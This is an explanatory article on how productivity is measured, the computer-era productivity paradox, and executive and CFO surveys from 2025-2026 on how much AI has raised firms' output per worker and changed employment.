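# Executive surveys on AI and productivity, and the productivity paradox since 2021

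## How productivity is measured and what the productivity paradox is

Productivity is the amount of output that a firm, an industry or a country gets from a given amount of input. Over decades, productivity growth limits how fast incomes can rise, so economists look for signs that a new technology, most recently artificial intelligence (AI), has changed that growth. Central banks, universities and consultancies have asked thousands of executives whether AI has made their firms more productive, and in the largest central-bank survey about nine in ten reported no change. Over the same years, US output per hour has grown faster than in the 2010s. Economists speak of a productivity paradox when a technology is widely used and considered important but its effect does not appear in measured productivity. The phrase goes back to the computers of the 1980s.

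### Output per hour and its sources

The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the official US figures, defines labor productivity as real output (output adjusted for price changes) divided by hours worked. For the business sector, output means value added, which is the value of what firms produce minus the materials, energy and services they buy. Hours include coffee breaks and machine downtime but not paid leave. The Bureau excludes government, households and nonprofit institutions from its business-sector figure because statisticians estimate their output mainly from what they pay their workers, so measured productivity would barely change even if actual productivity did. Many business surveys use a cruder ratio, sales per employee, which also changes when prices rise or staff work longer weeks.

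Because productivity is measured as output per hour, time saved with AI raises it only when the employee uses that time to produce more or the firm pays for fewer hours. If an employee finishes a report in three hours instead of five but spends the other two at work waiting for the next task, output and hours are unchanged, and so is measured productivity.

Output per hour can rise because workers have more or better equipment, which economists call capital deepening. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn’t more efficient* (Bove, 2026) gives the example of a construction worker who trades a shovel for a mechanical excavator. Output per hour can also rise when equipment per hour stays the same, for example because a firm finds a better method or because output moves from badly run firms to well-run ones. Total factor productivity (TFP), which older papers call multifactor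 productivity, is the part of output growth that growth in labor and capital does not account for.

The American economist Robert Solow worked out in 1957 how to separate the two. He started from a production function, Q = A × f(K, L), where output Q depends on capital K, labor L and a multiplier A that stands for the state of technology. He then assumed that markets are competitive, so that each input earns the value of what it adds, and that doubling both inputs doubles output. Under those assumptions an input's share of income equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1 percent, and the two shares add up to one. Output growth is then the capital share times the growth of capital, plus the labor share times the growth of hours, plus the growth of A. Subtracting the growth of hours from both sides gives the growth-accounting identity:

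**growth of output per hour = capital share × growth of capital per hour + TFP growth**

The Bureau's full version has one more term for labor quality, which covers changes in the education and experience of the workforce. The short form leaves this term out, so gains from better-qualified staff end up in TFP. Because TFP is calculated as what remains after the subtraction and is not observed directly, it also includes economies of scale, better management, shifts between industries and any errors in the other figures.

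One of those shifts in TFP comes from changes in utilization, which is how hard a firm works its existing staff and equipment, and has little to do with technology. When orders fall, firms often keep more staff than they need because they expect to want their skills later (labor hoarding), and they run their machines for fewer hours. When orders return, the same people and machines produce more, so TFP rises. Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, describes the usual correction for the United States. Statisticians cannot observe effort or how many hours a week machines run, but they can observe hours per worker, and a firm that is short of labor tends to make its people work both longer and harder. Fernald therefore estimates changes in utilization from changes in hours per worker, using coefficients estimated industry by industry, and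 subtracts them from TFP growth to get utilization-adjusted TFP growth. This estimate depends on the relationship between hours and effort staying the same.

A hypothetical bakery has value added of $1 million in its first year, and its staff work 10,000 hours, so output per hour is $100. In the second year, newer ovens raise capital per hour by 6 percent, and output per hour rises by 5 percent, to $105. If capital earns a third of the bakery's income, the ovens account for a third of 6 percent, or 2 percentage points of the growth in output per hour. The other 3 points are TFP growth. If 1 of those points came from staff being busy again after a slack first year, when they often stood waiting for customers, utilization-adjusted TFP grew by 2 percent.

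Suppose instead that the bakery buys no ovens. It can still reach $105 an hour by selling more bread with the same hours of work, or the same amount of bread with fewer hours.

| | First year | More output, same hours | Same output, fewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added | $1,000,000 | $1,050,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hours worked | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,524 |
| Output per hour | $100 | $105 | $105 |
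| Growth of output per hour | | 5% | 5% |
| of which capital deepening | | 0 points | about 1.7 points |
| of which TFP | | 5 points | about 3.3 points |

Output per hour can rise 5 percent because output grew or because hours fell. To tell whether customers got more bread or the staff lost 476 hours of work, one has to look at output and hours separately. The split between capital and TFP differs in the two cases, but it can also mislead. In the last column, capital per hour rises even though the bakery has invested nothing, because staff work fewer hours with the same ovens. Neither column shows why the change took place. Either result could come from a new AI system for planning the day's baking, or from a manager who stopped overstaffing the afternoon shift.

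### Changes in level and rates of growth

Official statistics usually give productivity growth as a rate per year. Executives often report the percentage by which AI has changed productivity over a longer period, such as the past three years. A gain of 3 percent over three years is a change in level, equivalent to about 1 percentage point of growth per year.

The conversion matters because the changes in national growth that economists argue over are small. Syverson, a University of Chicago economist writing in 2026 for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, compares US growth in output per hour of about 1.5 percent a year in the 2010s with about 2.2 percent since mid-2022. Over three years, that difference of 0.7 points a year adds up to about 2.1 percent. An AI gain of 3 percent reported in a survey would more than account for this if it held across the whole economy, while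 a gain of 1 percent would account for about half. Syverson calculates that over ten years the faster rate would leave GDP per head 7 percent higher than the slower one.

A lasting gain in productivity may also raise growth only temporarily. If a firm adopts a tool, becomes 3 percent more productive over three years and then finds no new uses for it, its productivity growth returns to the old rate in the fourth year. Its productivity stays 3 percent higher than it would have been without the tool, but the annual growth rate is higher only for those three years.

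The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports quarterly productivity growth at an annual rate, as if it continued for a full year, so a rise of 0.6 percent between two quarters appears as roughly 2.4 percent. This magnifies noise. In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), a regularly updated data series, growth in business-sector output per hour drops from 4.55 percent to 0.08 percent within two quarters. Technology does not change that fast, so a single quarter is poor evidence of whether AI is raising productivity.

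### Computers and the first paradox

In July 1987 Solow reviewed *Manufacturing Matters*, by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman, for the New York Times Book Review. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised manufacturing, but said they did not need to show a break in productivity growth to make their case. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow (1987) called this a cop-out. He wrote that everyone felt there had been a technological revolution, yet productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan. He added, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics."

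The slowdown Solow had in mind was large. *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) gives US labor productivity growth of 2.9 percent a year from 1948 to 1973 and 1.1 percent afterwards, while TFP growth fell from 1.9 percent to 0.2 percent. Triplett thinks Solow must have meant TFP, and the choice of measure affects how much of a paradox there was. If statisticians count a faster computer as more capital, as the US accounts do, a firm that buys one has more capital per hour worked, which should raise its labor productivity but not necessarily its TFP. Weak TFP growth among firms that buy computers would then be expected. But this doesn't explain why labor productivity also slowed. Triplett also quotes the economist Zvi Griliches, who considered the slowdown a problem but doubted that it was connected to computers.

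The simplest explanation economists offered was that there were too few computers to raise growth much. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then at the Federal Reserve Board, argued in 1994 that computing equipment made up only about 2 percent of the capital stock. Under the growth-accounting identity, an input that earns 1 percent of income and grows by 20 percent a year adds only 0.2 percentage points to growth, which is about what they found. Even when they assumed that computers earned unusually high returns, the figure rose only to 0.3 or 0.4.

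Other economists suspected that the statistics were at fault. Banks and insurers were among the heaviest users of computers, and a bank's output is hard to define, let alone measure. The statistics also left out some benefits, such as convenience. Still others thought computers were less useful than people believed, and they could point to many failed computer projects.

The explanation of the paradox that people now cite most often in connection with AI is that firms pay for a new technology first and get most of the benefit only after they have reorganised around it. In his 1990 essay *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. Factories had run on a central steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with an electric motor gained them little. The large gains came when each machine had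 its own motor and owners could lay out the whole building differently, but owners with a serviceable old plant had good reason to put that off. The later productivity J-curve model, in which measured productivity stalls before it rises, builds on the same idea.

Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, report that output per hour in US nonfarm business grew by about 2¾ percent a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, nearly double the average of the previous 25 years. Essentially the same method had led them to play down computers six years earlier, but this time they attributed about two-thirds of a speed-up of 1 percentage point between the two halves of the decade to the use of information technology and the production of computers. Business investment in computers had more than quadrupled in real terms since 1995, so there was finally enough equipment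 to affect productivity growth noticeably, and the makers of computers and chips had become far more efficient.

The late-1990s surge fits David's account of delay but does not prove it, because it fits equally well the view that computers had been too small a part of the capital stock to have much effect. Growth accounting cannot be used to choose between the two explanations, since it measures how much capital firms used, not how they reorganised their work. Oliner and Sichel say that their method captures only the proximate sources of growth.

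The surge ended after 2004. Business-sector output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004 and by 1.5 percent a year from 2005 to 2022, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (2026). The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Productivity* (2025) traces the slowdown to the industries that make and use information technology, which had also driven the acceleration, although most of the economy slowed. Slower TFP growth accounted for about 65 percent of the slowdown, and weaker growth in capital per worker for about a third. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the poor recovery after it held back investment, but they cannot be the whole cause, because growth in output per hour had already fallen in each year from 2002 to 2006. Economists still disagree about what else caused the slowdown. As a precedent for AI,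 the computer episode therefore suggests a long wait followed by roughly nine years of faster productivity growth.

### The puzzle since 2022

In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026) say the mixed signals in recent data resemble those from the early stages of the 1990s surge. They find no strong evidence yet of a lasting shift to faster growth, but note that people recognised the 1990s surge only once it was well under way.

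Today's puzzle resembles Solow's in that executives say their firms use AI, but most report little or no effect on productivity. Even where they do perceive a gain, as in an Atlanta Fed survey that Bove describes, it is larger than researchers can find in measures such as revenue. Productivity growth was slow in 1987, however, whereas this time it has picked up, and it did so too early for AI to be the obvious cause. Syverson dates the faster growth from the middle of 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, when spending on AI was still very small relative to the economy. AI may well be adding to growth by now, as Syverson allows, but something else seems to have started the pickup.

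## Central-bank surveys of executives in four countries

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) found in *Firm Data on AI* that about nine in ten executives see no effect of AI on productivity. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the 13 economists asked senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia the same questions. Earlier estimates of how many firms use AI had differed by more than a factor of ten, probably because researchers had asked different people different questions at different times. To get comparable answers, Yotzov and colleagues used existing panels run by three central banks and a university. They published a working paper in February 2026 and revised it in March.

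### The four panels

All four are representative panels, meaning standing groups of firms that researchers recruit to match the economy by size, industry and region.

| Panel | Run by | Since | Dates of the AI questions | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Business Uncertainty (US) | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta | 2014 | November 2025 | about 1,000 a month |
| Decision Maker Panel (UK) | Bank of England, with two universities | 2016 | November 2025 to January 2026 | about 2,500 a month |
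| Bundesbank Online Panel – Firms (Germany) | Deutsche Bundesbank | 2020 | January 2026 | about 2,500 to the AI questions |
| Business Outlook Scenarios Survey (Australia) | Macquarie University | 2024 | 1–8 December 2025 | 602 to the AI questions |

Recruiters for the US panel find executives through commercial and public records, telephone them to confirm their position and company, and then add them to a monthly online survey. A team at the University of Nottingham does the same for the Decision Maker Panel, starting from a random sample of British firms with at least ten employees. The Bank of England's *Monthly Decision Maker Panel data* (2026) describes that panel as a survey of chief financial officers, who make up nearly two-thirds of its respondents. The Bundesbank draws its sample from the German business register and includes firms with as few as one employee.

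The Atlanta Fed and the Bank of England do not pay their respondents. Executives take part to share their views, see the results and maintain their relationship with the central bank. Yotzov and colleagues consider the lack of payment an advantage because paid online surveys attract people who pretend to be executives. They cite research in which impostors made up as many as 80 percent of participants. Even when an unpaid panel matches the economy by industry and region, it can still be unrepresentative if the executives who agree to take part run different kinds of firms from those who refuse.

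Yotzov and colleagues also checked the US and UK panels against other data. They compared about ten years of reported sales and employment growth with GDP and national employment figures, and found that the series rose and fell together, including during the pandemic. They had rescaled the survey series to have the same average and variability as the national ones, so the match is in timing, not level. They then compared executives' forecasts for their own firms with the results a year later. In one set of almost 36,000 sales forecasts, executives who expected 10 points more growth than others went on to see about 5 points more on average. The forecasts were informative but exaggerated the differences between firms.

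For the UK, the researchers also compared survey answers with company accounts, and the figures for sales and staff agreed closely. These checks are good evidence that respondents know their firms' sales and staff numbers, but they do not test whether an executive can tell how much of a change in sales came from AI. The researchers had no comparable track record for the newer German and Australian panels.

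### What the executives reported

Yotzov and colleagues counted a firm as using AI if its executive ticked at least one of these items: text generation with large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), visual content creation, data processing with machine learning, image processing with machine learning, robotics, autonomous vehicles or "other". Text generation was the most common use, at 41 percent of firms. About 30 percent used AI to create visual content, a similar share used it to process data, and 9 percent used robotics.

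To measure productivity, the researchers asked executives to look back over three years and judge what AI had done to "the volume of sales per employee" at their firms. The word "volume" tells executives to leave out price rises. The measure still ignores changes in hours per worker and, unlike value added, does not subtract what a firm pays its suppliers, including suppliers of AI. Executives chose one of five answers:

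- an increase of more than 5 percent
- an increase of less than 5 percent
- no impact
- a decrease of less than 5 percent
- a decrease of more than 5 percent

They answered a matching question about the number of employees, and then both questions again for the next three years.

| | All four | US | UK | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | 69% | 78% | 71% | 65% | 59% |
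| No effect on productivity, past three years | 89% | 91% | 89% | 91% | 79% |
| Average effect on productivity, past three years | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.29% | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Average effect on employment, past three years | 0.00% | −0.09% | −0.14% | +0.07% | +0.32% |
| Expected effect on productivity, next three years | +1.44% | +2.25% | +1.86% | +0.87% | +0.92% |
| Expected effect on employment, next three years | −0.68% | −1.19% | −1.36% | −0.06% | +0.05% |

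On average, executives directly attributed a 0.29 percent gain in output per worker to AI over three years, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year. The averages are almost the same in the three larger panels. Australia's is higher, but its panel is the smallest and newest, and the researchers did not weight its answers by firm size. In the other three countries, they gave firms with more employees more weight, so "89 percent of firms" is closer to "firms with 89 percent of the employees".

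Yotzov and colleagues weighted each country in the four-country average by its number of responses. Germany supplied about two-fifths of them, so it influences the result far more than its share of the four economies would justify. This hardly matters for the past three years, when Germany and the United States had the same average. It lowers the result for the next three years, because US executives expect a gain more than twice as large as German executives do.

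The 89 percent of firms that reported no change in productivity include firms that don't use AI. If none of those non-users reported an effect, the 11 percent that did make up about 16 percent of AI users, and the other 84 percent of users reported no change. The average gain among users alone would then be about 0.4 percent.

Executives expect AI to have a much larger effect over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4 percent, although 60 percent still expect no effect on productivity. Yotzov and colleagues calculated the expected effect on output by adding the effects on sales per employee and on employment, whereas the CFO Survey, covered in the next section, asks about revenue directly. Their calculation gives an expected rise in output of about 0.8 percent, so roughly half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. The proportion is nearly three-quarters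 in the UK, while in Germany almost all of the expected gain would come from producing more with the same staff.

Across the four countries, the expected fall in employment amounts to about 1.75 million jobs by 2028. The British executives who expected cuts and said how they would make them attributed about two-thirds of the reduction to hiring fewer people and the rest to more of their staff leaving.

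### "Over 80 percent" and "nine in ten"

In their first abstract, in February 2026, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that over 80 percent of firms reported no impact from AI "on either employment or productivity", and news reports in early 2026 repeated that figure. They changed it to nine in ten in the March revision. By August the newer figure was appearing in headlines, such as Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026).

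The February and March abstracts used the same sample and gave the same forecasts, so the change in wording does not mean that firms became more sceptical. About 11 percent of firms reported some effect on productivity, and just under 10 percent reported some effect on employment. If no firm reported both effects, about 80 percent reported neither. If many firms reported both, the share reporting neither would be closer to 90 percent. "Over 80 percent" therefore safely describes the share of firms reporting neither effect, while "nine in ten" describes the answers to each question separately. Yotzov and colleagues do not explain why they changed the wording.

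### How five answers become an average

Executives chose a range rather than a number, so Yotzov and colleagues assigned each range a value. They counted an increase of less than 5 percent as 2.5 percent, an increase of more than 5 percent as 7.5 percent, and "no impact" as zero. Decreases got the same values with a minus sign. The invented distribution below gives nearly the same average as the real survey.

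| Answer | Share of firms | Assigned value | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase of more than 5% | 1% | +7.5% | +0.075 |
| Increase of less than 5% | 9% | +2.5% | +0.225 |
| No impact | 89% | 0% | 0 |
| Decrease of less than 5% | 1% | −2.5% | −0.025 |
| Decrease of more than 5% | 0% | −7.5% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | +0.275 |

The average of about 0.28 percent depends heavily on counting the 89 percent of firms that reported no impact as zero. An executive who ticks "no impact" may mean that AI has changed nothing, or that any change was too small to notice. At a firm with about 100 employees, the typical size in the Decision Maker Panel, a productivity gain of half a percent equals half of one person's work, and sales can easily vary by several percent in a year for other reasons.

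If every firm in the "no impact" row had in fact gained half a percent, the average would rise by 0.89 × 0.5, or about 0.45 points, from 0.28 to 0.72 percent. More plausibly, only AI users gained. If 69 percent of firms use AI and 11 percent reported an effect, the remaining 58 percent of firms would add 0.29 points, bringing the average to about 0.57 percent. Small gains that executives overlook could therefore double the average while the share reporting no impact stayed at 89 percent.

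The average also depends on the other assigned values. If the firms with small changes had typically seen 1 percent instead of 2.5 percent, the average would fall to about 0.16 percent. The top category has no upper limit, so a firm that became 30 percent more productive counts the same as one that gained 6 percent. If the 1 percent of firms in that category had gained 30 percent each, the average would be 0.5 percent. The confidence intervals that Yotzov and colleagues give for their averages account for sampling error but not for uncertainty about the value each answer represents.

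The forecast is even more sensitive to the value assigned to large gains. Of all firms, 25 percent expect a small productivity gain, which adds about 0.6 percentage points to the forecast, and 12 percent expect a large one, which adds about 0.9. Firms that expect a loss reduce the total slightly. About three-fifths of the expected gain therefore comes from the 12 percent of firms that expect a large one, and that share depends on the assumption that "more than 5 percent" means 7.5 percent.

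### Which firms use AI, and which report gains

The most detailed breakdown is for the UK, where the researchers could link answers to company accounts. Larger firms, firms that pay better and firms with higher output per worker are more likely to use AI. With the other characteristics held equal, a firm with twice as many employees is 3 or 4 percentage points more likely to use it. Firms whose directors are ten years older on average are about 6 points less likely. Young firms also use AI more, but that difference disappears, and even reverses slightly, once the researchers account for the directors' age and the other characteristics.

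Firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were more likely to use AI, but the relationship is weak. Firms with productivity growth 10 points higher were 2 points more likely to use it. This does not show that AI caused the growth, since good managers may raise productivity in other ways and also be quick to try new tools.

British firms in information and communications report the largest productivity gain from AI, 0.8 percent over three years. Professional and scientific services and manufacturing follow at 0.5 percent, and construction reports almost none. Industries where more firms use AI do not always report larger gains. In finance and insurance, 86 percent of firms use it, but the reported gain is only 0.3 percent. Hotels and restaurants have the lowest use, at 58 percent, and report a gain of 0.4 percent. They also say AI has reduced their employment by 0.4 percent, which implies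 that it let them make about the same sales with slightly fewer people. Each industry's figure comes from a small part of the sample, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points may be chance.

Executives in information and communications also expect the largest gain over the next three years, 2.8 percent. Those in administrative and support services, which include call centres and staffing agencies, expect 2.5 percent, although they have seen only about 0.2 percent so far. Larger and better-paying firms, and those with younger directors, expect more from AI.

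The executives surveyed do not use AI much themselves. In a typical week, 28 percent do not use it at all, 41 percent use it for up to an hour, 24 percent for one to five hours and 7 percent for more than five hours. Yotzov and colleagues estimate an average of 1.5 hours, with little difference between countries. In the UK, 15 percent of chief executives use AI for more than five hours a week, compared with 3 percent of finance chiefs, who make up most of the panel. Finance chiefs can easily see whether sales per employee have changed, but they may be less likely to notice time savings within a team, such as designers finishing their drafts a day sooner.

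### What employees say

In December 2025, the researchers also asked about 3,000 US residents the questions about employment and productivity through the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, a monthly survey of people aged 20 to 64. For the comparison, they kept only wage and salary employees and weighted the answers to match the population by age, sex, education and earnings.

| Effect of AI at the respondent's firm | US executives | US employees |
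|---|---|---|
| Productivity, past three years | +0.24% | +0.49% |
| Employment, past three years | −0.09% | +0.33% |
| Productivity, next three years | +2.25% | +0.92% |
| Employment, next three years | −1.19% | +0.45% |

Employees report twice the productivity gain that executives do for the past three years, but they expect less than half the gain executives expect over the next three. The two groups disagree more about jobs, with executives expecting AI to reduce employment at their firms and employees expecting it to add jobs.

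Executives have better information than employees about employment over the next three years, since they decide how many people to hire. It is less clear which group knows more about past productivity. Employees see the time they save on a task, which may never show up in sales. But most of them do not know their employer's sales per worker, which is what the researchers asked about, and some may have answered from a general impression of how useful AI is. The gap of a quarter of a percentage point is also small compared with the uncertainty from assigning numbers to ranges.

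The employees report using generative AI at work for about 1.8 hours a week, slightly more than the executives. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because employees estimated their use in the previous week, while executives chose a range for a typical week and for AI of any kind. This amount of use limits the possible gains. If an employee uses AI for 1.8 hours to do work that would otherwise take 2.3 hours, they save half an hour, or about 1.3 percent of a 40-hour week. The firm's sales per employee rise by that much only if everyone saves as much time and spends all of it producing more.

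### Problems that a better sample would not solve

To say how AI has affected sales per employee, an executive has to guess what the figure would have been without AI, even if they know the accounts well. Over the same three years, the firm may also have lost a large customer, raised its prices or replaced a manager. An executive who has just paid for an AI system may credit it with a good year that would have happened anyway. If staff use AI on their own initiative, the executive may instead attribute the results to their hard work.

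The panels leave out firms founded after the researchers drew their samples. Yotzov and colleagues point out that AI may create jobs at new firms, and that Americans have been starting businesses at a much higher rate since 2021 than before the pandemic. The panels could also miss the largest productivity gains if AI spreads as electric motors did in Paul David's account, because those gains could appear at new firms that organise their work around AI from the start.

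Executives can also report only on their own firms. If AI helps one insurer win customers from another, the first insurer's sales per employee may rise while the second's fall. The second insurer's executive would probably blame the fall on a competitor rather than on AI, so averaging the two answers would overstate the industry's gain.

Whether a firm uses AI is also a weak measure of how much AI it uses. A company where one person writes advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its claims department. The US Census Bureau's figures are much lower than the Atlanta Fed's. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 percent of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32 percent when larger firms get more weight. The Atlanta Fed's panel, weighted in a similar way, gives 78 percent for November 2025,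 so weighting explains only part of the gap. Executives who see a list that includes machine learning and robotics may remember uses they would not think of if asked a more general question, and a senior manager may know of uses that another respondent does not.

Among the adopters in the Census data, 57 percent used AI in three or fewer functions. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, which falls between the adoption rates in the two business surveys. If most use is this light, 69 percent adoption with almost no effect on productivity is less of a paradox than it first appears. The executives' answers would then be little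 guide to what AI does for a firm that uses it heavily.

### How the answers have changed

Only the British panel had included the AI questions before the international survey. From February–April 2025 to the winter of 2025–26, the share of UK firms using AI rose from 61 to 71 percent. The share of executives who never used it fell from 45 to 25 percent, and executives' average use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. Executives also raised their forecast for productivity gains over the following three years from 1.5 to 1.9 percent, and their forecast for the fall in employment from 0.8 to 1.4 percent.

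Yotzov and colleagues planned to repeat the questions twice a year from 2026, and later results show larger gains. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, a newsletter on AI and the American workforce, summarises a further revision of *Firm Data on AI* that was available by late October. In this revision, 78 percent of firms use AI, up from 69 percent. Executives estimate that AI has added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years, or about 0.6 percent in total, roughly twice the earlier figure. They expect it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years, or about 1.8 percent in total, up from an earlier forecast of 1.4 percent. The average effect on employment so far is still close to zero. A subset of US respondents expects to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year, a cost which sales per employee does not reflect.

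UK firms in the Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel now estimate that AI has raised their productivity by around 0.5 percent over the past three years, up from 0.29 percent in the winter survey. The newer figure comes from the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* of 5 November, as quoted in *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026), a commentary for British company directors. The Bank describes the effect on UK productivity growth so far as modest.

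The answers need not have changed much to produce an increase of this size. With the values Yotzov and colleagues assigned, each 1 percent of firms that moves from "no impact" to a small gain adds 0.025 points to the average. If such moves explain the whole increase, about 8 percent of firms moved, and roughly four in five British firms would still report no effect. The two three-year periods overlap by about two years, so most of the extra gain must have come in the past year, unless executives have changed their minds about the earlier years.

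The newer British figure provides a first, rough check on the forecasts. In early 2025, UK executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.5 percent over three years. At an even pace, about half of that gain, or 0.75 percent, would have come by the autumn of 2026. Executives reported a gain of 0.5 percent over the previous three years, a period that began more than a year before the forecast. So far, AI has raised productivity less than they expected, unless most of the gain comes in the second half of the forecast period.

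## The CFO Survey: gains executives perceive and gains their figures imply

Executives in the four-country survey gave one answer about sales per employee, which Yotzov and colleagues could not check against a separate revenue figure. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 US financial executives how AI had changed output per worker, revenue and employment at their firms. On average, the executives perceived a 1.8 percent gain in output per worker in 2025, but the effects they reported on revenue and employment imply a gain of only about 0.6 percent.

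### The sample and the questions

Most of the answers come from the CFO Survey, a quarterly survey that Duke University began in 1996 and has run with the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta since 2020. Its panel has about 2,500 members, mostly chief financial officers. Between 11 November and 8 December 2025, 602 of them answered the questions on AI, or 24 percent of the panel and 45 percent of the members who had taken part in the previous two years. From mid-December to mid-January, the researchers added 132 answers from Duke alumni and from finance chiefs they reached through Nasdaq and Financial Executives International, a professional association.

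The median firm has 118 employees and revenue of $46 million. About 22 percent of the firms have at least 500 employees, the researchers' cutoff for a large firm. Finance, manufacturing, professional services and information technology supply the most respondents. Most of the published averages count every firm equally. When the researchers reweighted the answers to match the national mix of sectors and firm sizes, and gave larger employers more influence, the average productivity gains moved by no more than about 0.1 percentage points. The fall in employment that executives expected for 2026 grew from about 0.1 to almost 0.4 percent, because larger firms expect deeper cuts.

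The researchers published *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* as a working paper in March 2026 and revised it in May. The March version has 748 responses rather than 734 and gives 16 December as the end of the main survey, but its averages are the same. Figures here come from the May version and its appendix unless attributed to the March version.

Executives chose one of seven answers for each outcome, first for the past 12 months and then for the next 12. As in the four-country survey, the researchers turned the ranges into numbers.

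| Effect of AI on the outcome | Range | Assigned value |
|---|---|---|
| Increased significantly | more than 10% | +15% |
| Increased moderately | 5.1 to 10% | +7.5% |
| Increased somewhat | 1 to 5% | +3% |
| Little to no change | | 0 |
| Decreased somewhat | 1 to 5% | −3% |
| Decreased moderately | 5.1 to 10% | −7.5% |
| Decreased significantly | more than 10% | −15% |

The results exclude executives who ticked "unsure". Firms that had spent nothing on AI also answered, since their staff may use free tools. About 59 percent of firms spent money on AI in 2025, and 85 percent expected to in 2026.

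### Perceived and implied gains

The perceived gain is the executive's direct answer about output per worker. To get the implied gain, the researchers subtracted one of the executive's other answers from another:

**implied gain = AI-attributed change in revenue − AI-attributed change in employment**

A hypothetical insurance broker would have had revenue of $20 million and 100 employees without AI. Its finance chief ticks "increased moderately" for output per worker, "increased somewhat" for revenue and "decreased somewhat" for employment. The perceived gain is 7.5 percent. The implied gain is the 3 percent rise in revenue minus the 3 percent fall in employment, 3 − (−3), or 6 percent. Calculating it in dollars gives almost the same result, since $20.6 million divided among 97 employees is about $212,400 each, 6.2 percent more than $200,000. The perceived gain is 1.5 points higher than the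 implied gain, although both are meant to describe the same thing.

| | 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gain, all firms | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain, all firms | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Perceived gain, large firms | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| Implied gain, large firms | about 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Perceived gain, small firms | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Implied gain, small firms | about 0.5% | 1.6% |

The 2025 implied gains by firm size are calculated here from the average revenue and employment effects that Baslandze and colleagues report. They describe the 2026 figures, 1.6 and 2.4 percent, as medians, but these must be means, because the median implied gain across all firms is zero and weighting the two figures by the number of small and large firms gives the overall mean of 1.8 percent.

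Large and small firms both expect AI to raise their revenue by about 1.8 percent in 2026. The implied productivity gain is higher at large firms because they expect AI to reduce their employment by 0.7 percent, while small firms expect a tiny increase.

A minority of firms accounts for these averages. According to the *Internet Appendix to “Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce”* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), the implied gain for 2025 is zero even at the 75th percentile, so no more than a quarter of firms had a positive implied gain. But at least a quarter perceived a gain of 1 percent or more. Many CFOs evidently reported higher output per worker while selecting "little to no change" for both revenue and employment.

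The gap appears in all four sectors that the researchers compare. Implied gains for 2025 were about 0.8 percent in finance and, in the March version, roughly 0.4 percent in manufacturing and construction and in low-skill services such as retail and hospitality. For 2026, executives' answers imply gains of more than 2 percent in finance and in high-skill services, which include information, health care and professional firms. Among firms that had spent money on AI in 2025, implied gains for that year ranged from 0.8 to 1.5 percent in the March version, depending on the sector.

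Broad answer categories can create a gap between perceived and implied gains on their own. If AI raises a firm's revenue by 0.6 percent and cuts its staff by 0.6 percent, output per worker rises by about 1.2 percent. A finance chief answering accurately would tick "increased somewhat" for output per worker and "little to no change" for revenue and staff, which gives a perceived gain of 3 percent and an implied gain of zero. But this can't explain much of the gap in 2025, because executives attributed almost no change in employment to AI that year. The researchers also recalculated the averages using the lower and upper ends of the ranges, and the gap remained.

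### Does revenue arrive later?

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap arises mostly because firms sell the additional output some time after their staff learn to use AI, work faster and improve their products. In the Richmond Fed's *What CFOs Say About AI Adoption* (2026), John Graham, the Duke professor who directs the survey, says a company might spend the first half of 2026 training its employees, produce more in the second half and sell much of the extra output in 2027. The researchers connect this delay with the productivity J-curve and with Solow's remark about computers.

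As evidence, they point out that the perceived gain for 2025 and the implied gain for 2026 are both 1.8 percent, and that the two are close in each of the four sectors. This is the expected pattern if revenue follows perceived improvement by a year.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2026 figure is a forecast that the same executives made in the same questionnaire. Many of the firms behind the forecast had also not yet spent anything on AI. The share of firms investing was expected to rise from 59 to 85 percent, mostly because small firms were starting. Small firms expected the effect of AI on their revenue to rise from 0.5 to 1.8 percent, while large firms expected it to rise from 1.0 to 1.8 percent. A company that buys its first AI subscriptions in 2026 and expects higher revenue that year is predicting a quick return, not a delayed return on earlier spending. A better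 test would be whether the firms that perceived gains in 2025 are the ones whose revenue rises in 2026, which sector averages cannot show.

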